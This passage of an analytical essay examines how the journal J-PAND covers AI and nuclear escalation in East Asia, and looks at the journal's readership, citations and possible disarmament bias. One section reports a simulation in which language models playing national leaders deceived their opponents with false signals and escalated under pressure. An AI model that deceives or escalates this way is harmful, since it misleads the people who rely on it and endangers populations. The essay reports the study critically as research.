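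Also in the 2024 feature, Benjamin Zala wrote that American allies are acquiring conventional weapons that could affect the nuclear balance when combined with American ones, and proposed that allies prepare to manage crises together. Ulrich Kühn and Heather Williams argued for informal rules on military behaviour that could include China and cover new technologies. In the project's concluding report, published by RECNA, Van Jackson listed insensitivity to the pressures on an opponent's leaders among the factors that add to nuclear risk. An AI system that recommends a forceful signal could make that problem worse if it does not account for how frightened the other side already is.

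The journal continued this line of work in its 2025 feature on nuclear stability in East Asia. In *Addressing the Growing Risks of Nuclear Use in East Asia*, Wolfsthal and Dalton (2025) argue that the region's politics and military trends are raising the risk of both deliberate and accidental use. The practical proposals are in a companion report outside the journal, which they wrote with the journal's editor, Fumihiko Yoshida, and the former diplomat Michiru Nishida.

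In *A Joint Set of Recommendations for Avoiding Nuclear Danger in Northeast Asia*, Wolfsthal, Dalton and colleagues (2025) describe a computer link between Washington and Moscow that puts a message on a screen in the other capital without a phone call. They find no similar system in Northeast Asia and suggest extending this one or building copies. They also want more countries, including North Korea, to announce missile tests in advance. Both measures would help with false alarms, since a leader could ask about a suspicious launch or know about it beforehand. However, a government's denial that it was attacking would prove little, because a real attacker would deny it too.

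Wolfsthal and colleagues mention AI as a tool for manipulating information. Commercial satellites and cheap drones make it harder to surprise a neighbour, but they warn that "not everything a country can see is necessarily the truth". As a remedy, they propose a joint centre where experts from several countries would examine public data. The centre might expose a faked image in the days before a war, but it would be far too slow once missiles were in the air.

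Getting China to take part would be difficult, because Chinese officials have told the Americans that guard rails might only encourage the United States to behave recklessly. *Nuclear Hotlines*, the journal's history of crisis communication, describes a more hopeful precedent. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both, and it has operated ever since.

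### AI outside the nuclear system

Keeping AI out of nuclear command would not remove the danger. SIPRI (2025) argues that AI in non-nuclear military systems can also affect nuclear escalation. Such systems may leave leaders less time to decide, and opaque advice from software may bias them towards acting. Autonomous weapons that can find and destroy nuclear forces may also threaten a country's second-strike capability, which could tempt its leaders to launch nuclear weapons early.

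East Asian specialists disagree about conventional counterforce weapons, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. Bowers (2022), in *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia*, a paper for the RECNA project, considers them the most dangerous threat to strategic stability in the region. He points to better surveillance, precision missiles and missile defences, and argues that what matters is whether the other side believes they would work. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, make the case in J-PAND for conventional counterforce. The idea has an obvious attraction for a disarmament journal, because a conventional missile could do a job that now belongs to a nuclear one. But if AI makes those missiles better at finding nuclear launchers, the other side may prepare its own forces to launch more quickly.

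Horowitz's point that a secure second strike makes states more careful with AI suggests that the journal's warnings apply most to countries with small, exposed arsenals, such as North Korea. The United States has less reason to automate because its submarines are hidden, but it would lose that reason for restraint if AI helped to find them.

### Language models in a simulated crisis

In early 2026 researchers at King's College London tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, an American defence research body, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played a national leader with intelligence assessments, a chain of command and a set of options for escalating. All three deceived their opponents by signalling intentions they did not plan to carry out. They reasoned well about their opponents' psychology, but they all escalated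 under pressure, and when the pressure was acute none chose to accommodate, withdraw or de-escalate.

This is a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to launch, which supports Crawford's Rule 14. It is much weaker evidence about AI in early warning, because software that classifies heat signals from a satellite does a very different job from a chatbot playing a president. The three models, all now out of date, also acted as leaders rather than advisers, no lives were at stake, and the options they were given may have affected their choices.

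It is also hard to know how people would have done in the same simulation. According to the journal's article on Korea, players resembling national leaders in Cold War war games were extremely reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the article also describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American exercise involving the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. The players followed the official strategy faithfully, and the game ended in general nuclear war with half a billion dead. Escalation in a game may therefore come from the plan or the rules as much as from the player. To separate these causes, researchers would need to put people and models through the same crisis.

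### Could AI give leaders more time?

Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent nuclear escalation, provided governments understand the risks better. It could, for instance, save time. Suppose a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and officers spend ten of them checking sensor reports. If software did the same checks in two minutes, the leader would have eight more minutes to think, telephone the other side or wait for radar confirmation.

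AI could also help well before a crisis. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predictive maintenance and operational planning among the possible benefits. Repairing a radar before it fails, for example, removes a source of bad data. The paper also warns that some risks are inherent in machine learning.

Crawford acknowledges that armed forces value the speed of AI, but her argument has a real gap because she doesn't consider whether that speed could give leaders longer to think. Still, leaders might not get the time saved. A military might use it to prepare an earlier launch, or a rival's faster weapons might use it up. Much depends on whether a country plans to launch on warning, meaning to fire before the enemy's missiles land. Better warning software is much more likely to benefit a country with a secure second-strike capability.

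### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Vladislav Chernavskikh, a SIPRI researcher, is more cautious. In Global Issues' *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026), he says that states broadly accept the principle of human control but have not agreed on what it means in practice. A president who has five minutes to approve an option recommended by software is technically in control, but perhaps not in the way most people would want.

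Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a broader claim, Voice of America reported, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. Russia and North Korea, the other two nuclear powers in the region that J-PAND has studied closely, were not part of it.

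## Who reads the journal, and does its disarmament stance shape its coverage of AI?

People open or download J-PAND's articles far more often than scholars cite them. The journal's page lists 185,000 downloads and views a year. That appears to be the total for 2023, because RECNA's *Annual Report 2023* gives 184,565, up from 172,866 the year before. In August 2025, a profile of RECNA in the report by Wolfsthal and colleagues put the number at more than 200,000 a year. The profile gives no source, but two more years of the same growth would have brought the total to about 210,000.

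### Many downloads, few citations

The best-known measure of a journal's academic influence is its impact factor, the average number of citations in one year to the articles it published in the previous two years. J-PAND's fell from 0.7 in 2022 to 0.5 in 2023. According to RECNA, the 2022 figure was based on 54 citations to the 74 articles the journal published in 2020 and 2021. Ten more citations would have raised it to almost 0.9. The fall in 2023 may reflect a difference of only fifteen or twenty citations, too few to show that the journal is losing influence.

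J-PAND scored 1.3 in 2023 on CiteScore, a similar measure from the Scopus database that averages citations over four years. Taylor & Francis updates these figures every summer, so newer ones probably exist, but web searches found none.

Scopus, the Directory of Open Access Journals, and Clarivate's Emerging Sources Citation Index all list the journal, which helps researchers find its articles. The Clarivate listing also brought an impact factor, which Yoshida, the editor-in-chief, presents in the annual report as new international recognition. But having an impact factor is weak evidence of quality because, according to the same report, Clarivate changed its policy in July 2022 and automatically gave one to every journal in that index.

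Comparing the journal's figures with those of other journals is more useful. Taylor & Francis publishes the same kinds of figures for *The Nonproliferation Review*, *Global Change, Peace & Security* and a journal on peace operations.

| Journal | Downloads and views a year | Impact factor, 2023 | CiteScore, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PAND | 185,000 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| *The Nonproliferation Review* | 68,000 | Not listed | 0.7 |
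| *Global Change, Peace & Security* | 50,000 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Journal on peace operations | 164,000 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

J-PAND does well against *The Nonproliferation Review*, the journal closest to it in subject. *Global Change, Peace & Security* has a much higher CiteScore but barely a quarter of the views, so CiteScore and views measure different things.

One reason is that only people who write academic articles can add to a citation count. Students, teachers, journalists, campaigners and officials may read a policy article without citing it in a journal. J-PAND was meant to reach such readers from the start. Asia Research News reported in 2018 that the journal was free "to encourage public debate". Reports by think tanks and foundations cite policy articles, but the citation indexes mostly cover journals and books.

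The two-year window also puts the journal at a disadvantage. If a scholar cites a 2023 article in January 2026, the citation adds nothing to the impact factor, because only articles from 2024 and 2025 count. Research on military AI takes time to write and publish, so many citations come too late to count.

### What a download does not show

The publisher's total combines downloads with views, so someone who closes an article after ten seconds counts as much as someone who reads it to the end. The figure doesn't show readers' countries or occupations, or whether they acted on what they read.

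Views are also spread unevenly across articles. By RECNA's count, J-PAND had published 222 articles by early 2024. One had more than 100,000 views, nine had between 10,000 and 40,000, 19 had between 5,000 and 10,000, and the other 193 had fewer than 5,000 each. The most popular is by Masao Tomonaga, a visiting professor at RECNA. RECNA doesn't give its title, but it is probably his 2019 survey of the atomic bombs' effects on the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which Nagasaki University (2019) recommended to readers when it announced that issue. Part of the journal's large audience therefore comes for the history of the bombings, and the annual total is a poor measure of interest in AI.

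The count for a single article is a better guide. *False Sense of Supremacy*, Favaro and Williams's article on technology and the war in Ukraine, had 4,807 views about a year after publication. That is a lot for J-PAND, where only 29 articles had passed 5,000. Yet Crossref, the registry that publishers use to link references, had recorded no citations of it.

### Who has used the articles on AI?

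Four works from December 2025 and 2026 cite the journal's 2023 articles on AI, though two do so only in passing.

*Waltzing into uncertainty*, by Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University, is one of these. Zatsepina lists Nadibaidze and Miotto's work among nine on how AI challenges the belief that human reason can keep nuclear decisions under control. Later she writes that AI's effect on escalation depends less on technical capacity than on how others perceive its purpose. This is very close to Nadibaidze and Miotto's argument, but she credits it to another scholar, James Johnson.

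Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, list the same article among ten works to show that research on Chinese and Russian views of military AI is plentiful. They then compare Chinese and Russian military writing in the original languages, which that article did not do. Their own article appeared in the journal of the Baltic Defence College in Estonia and was written partly for people who teach officers, who are not an obvious audience for a disarmament journal. Being listed among ten works shows only that scholars know the article exists, not that it changed anyone's mind.

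Other authors have relied more on Favaro and Williams's article. Tracy's *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026), in Texas National Security Review, cites it twice, first for the claim that false expectations of technological supremacy helped to start the war, and then for its finding that hypersonic missiles do not seem to have given Moscow a strategic advantage.

Tracy's own conclusion is fairly reassuring. He studied four Russian weapons, including two hypersonic missiles and a cheap glide bomb, and found that outside experts had overrated some and underrated others before Russia used them. Once the weapons had been used, people came to treat them as ordinary. Tracy suggests that this may reduce both the owner's overconfidence and the rival's fear, which might make escalation less likely. He has thus used a J-PAND article about nuclear danger to support the view that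 new weapons usually change war less than people expect.

A chapter on escalation in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* (2026), part of its annual report on global catastrophic risks, relies more heavily on the journal. Its author, Wilfred Wan, directs SIPRI's programme on weapons of mass destruction. Two of his seven references are to J-PAND. He cites one of them, Kühn and Williams's 2024 article on informal rules of military behaviour, when proposing that states exchange views on which actions they would see as escalatory.

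The other is Favaro and Williams, from whom Wan borrows the phrase "false sense of supremacy". He applies it to states in general, arguing that they tend to believe advanced weapons let them control escalation and that this belief makes them behave more aggressively. The original J-PAND article examined only Russia, in one war. Wan may be right about other states, but the article can't show that, and a reader of the risk report could easily mistake a claim about Russia for an established pattern.

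Some of these readers already had connections to people or institutions involved with the journal. Tracy thanks participants in a workshop at IFSH, the Hamburg institute where the special issue's guest editor works, and RECNA hosted the director of Wan's institute, SIPRI, at a round table in March 2024. Experts on nuclear weapons and new technology form a small community, so these citations may be better evidence of the journal's standing within it than of its reach beyond it.

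None of the four works is a government or UN document, and it is unclear whether officials have used the AI articles. Officials often read things they never cite, so even a thorough search of public documents would miss some use. RECNA does try to reach diplomats on other subjects. In December 2025, during talks on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, RECNA and the Council on Strategic Risks, an American research group, held an event linked to the journal's special issue on biological threats (RECNA 2026).

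### Does the stance decide the conclusions?

The journal's stance affects which subjects it covers. Yoshida writes in the annual report that a series of articles on "irreversibility", or how to stop states from rearming after they disarm, expressed the view that preparation for abolition must continue even in hard times. RECNA also committed $120,000 from a Nagasaki family's donation of about 100 million yen to a project with the Federation of American Scientists. The project's aim from the start was to recommend ways of relying less on nuclear weapons, and papers from it became J-PAND's 2025 feature on East Asia.

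The conclusions are less predictable, as the policy report that Yoshida co-wrote for the same project does not call for immediate abolition. Wolfsthal and colleagues want governments to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons for anything beyond "core nuclear deterrence", and so accept that this core will remain for now. They encourage American allies to press the United States to stay active in the region's security, and propose considering closer cooperation on missile defence. These recommendations suggest that the group tolerates answers other than abolition.

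The articles on AI are just as moderate. Favaro and Williams recommend risk reduction and arms control, Nadibaidze and Miotto point to confidence-building measures, and Crawford proposes a voluntary code for nuclear command. None of the articles offers abolition as the main remedy. Their proposals fall within the journal's scope, which includes arms control, but do little for its stated goals of faster disarmament under the NPT and wider support for the ban treaty. They could even work against those goals, because governments will feel less pressure to give up nuclear weapons if hotlines and rules about AI make the weapons safer to keep.

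The journal's formal safeguards don't rule out bias in what it publishes. Anonymous review stops a reviewer from favouring a friend or a famous name, but the reviewer can still see what the article argues. The publisher's statement that opinions belong to the authors is a legal disclaimer and doesn't affect how editors choose between manuscripts. Bias could also enter before review, either at the editors' first screening or because authors who believe in deterrence submit elsewhere. J-PAND's page doesn't give an acceptance rate, while *The Nonproliferation Review* reports accepting 35% of submissions, but a rate wouldn't show which conclusions the editors had rejected.

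The authors' employers are slightly better evidence. When *False Sense of Supremacy* came out, Favaro worked at the AI company Anthropic, and Williams worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Williams is also on the board of *The Nonproliferation Review*. Neither employer campaigns for abolition, so J-PAND has at least published work on AI from outside its own movement. However, an employer is a poor guide to what someone thinks. Anthropic has its own reasons to care about AI risk, and an author from an AI company could lean towards or away from alarm for reasons unrelated to disarmament.

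Supporting disarmament does not always give a journal reason to prefer bad news about AI. Inspectors might one day use AI to check that a country has dismantled its warheads, and an editor who wants to abolish nuclear weapons would have good reason to publish a hopeful article about that. The pressure towards alarming findings is probably strongest on the narrower question of whether AI makes nuclear deterrence more dangerous.

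### Is J-PAND gloomier than other journals?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin of Stanford University describes the prevailing view of AI in nuclear weapons systems as "predominantly negative", mainly because writers fear for strategic stability and expect more accidental or inadvertent escalation. This suggests that articles published elsewhere are no less alarming than those in J-PAND, so even if every J-PAND article on AI were alarming, that would not prove the journal biased.

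Lin's remark is a reasonable impression from an experienced specialist, but his evidence is too informal to serve as a measurement. On 26 February 2025 he used the Perplexity chatbot to look for works published since 2022 that contained the terms "artificial intelligence" and "nuclear weapons", and got several hundred hits. He doesn't say how many were negative, or how he or the chatbot judged them. He also left out articles by the US military or about its views, and articles on the use of AI in arms control and verification. Both exclusions probably made the remaining works more negative overall, since military writers have more reason to see benefits in AI, and verification is one of its more hopeful uses. J-PAND's own articles may have been among the hits.

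Individual articles give the impression some support. Zatsepina's article appeared in a Cambridge University Press journal with no disarmament mission, and it is at least as pessimistic as anything J-PAND seems to have published on AI. She considers several ways AI might make deterrence more stable, such as more reliable threat detection, but argues that they depend on trust and openness that rarely exist. She asks whether more AI would bring more stability, and writes that "under current conditions, the answer is no". Nadibaidze and Miotto take a milder position in J-PAND, since they think much depends on what governments believe.

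J-PAND's contributors may differ from other writers more in their hopes for agreements than in their fears about AI. Lin thinks nuclear rivals are very unlikely to agree on acceptable limits to military AI, because inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it. He would rather have each country restrain itself. He lists conditions that make a use of AI less risky, such as people having time to check the output, a clear way to tell whether it is right, and the rest of the system working without the AI. By that standard, using AI to predict when a missile part will fail is much safer than asking it what an enemy intends. J-PAND seems to have published nothing that weighs particular uses in this way. Its contributors prefer shared rules, as one might expect in a disarmament journal, but so does Wan, who was writing elsewhere.

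A proper test for bias would have readers classify articles on AI and nuclear weapons from several journals over the same years as alarming, reassuring or mixed, without knowing which journal published each one. J-PAND has published too few such articles for this to work yet. Suppose 80% of all articles on the subject were alarming. An unbiased journal that published three would have a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of publishing only alarming ones. If it did, outsiders could not distinguish it from a journal that had rejected every reassuring manuscript.
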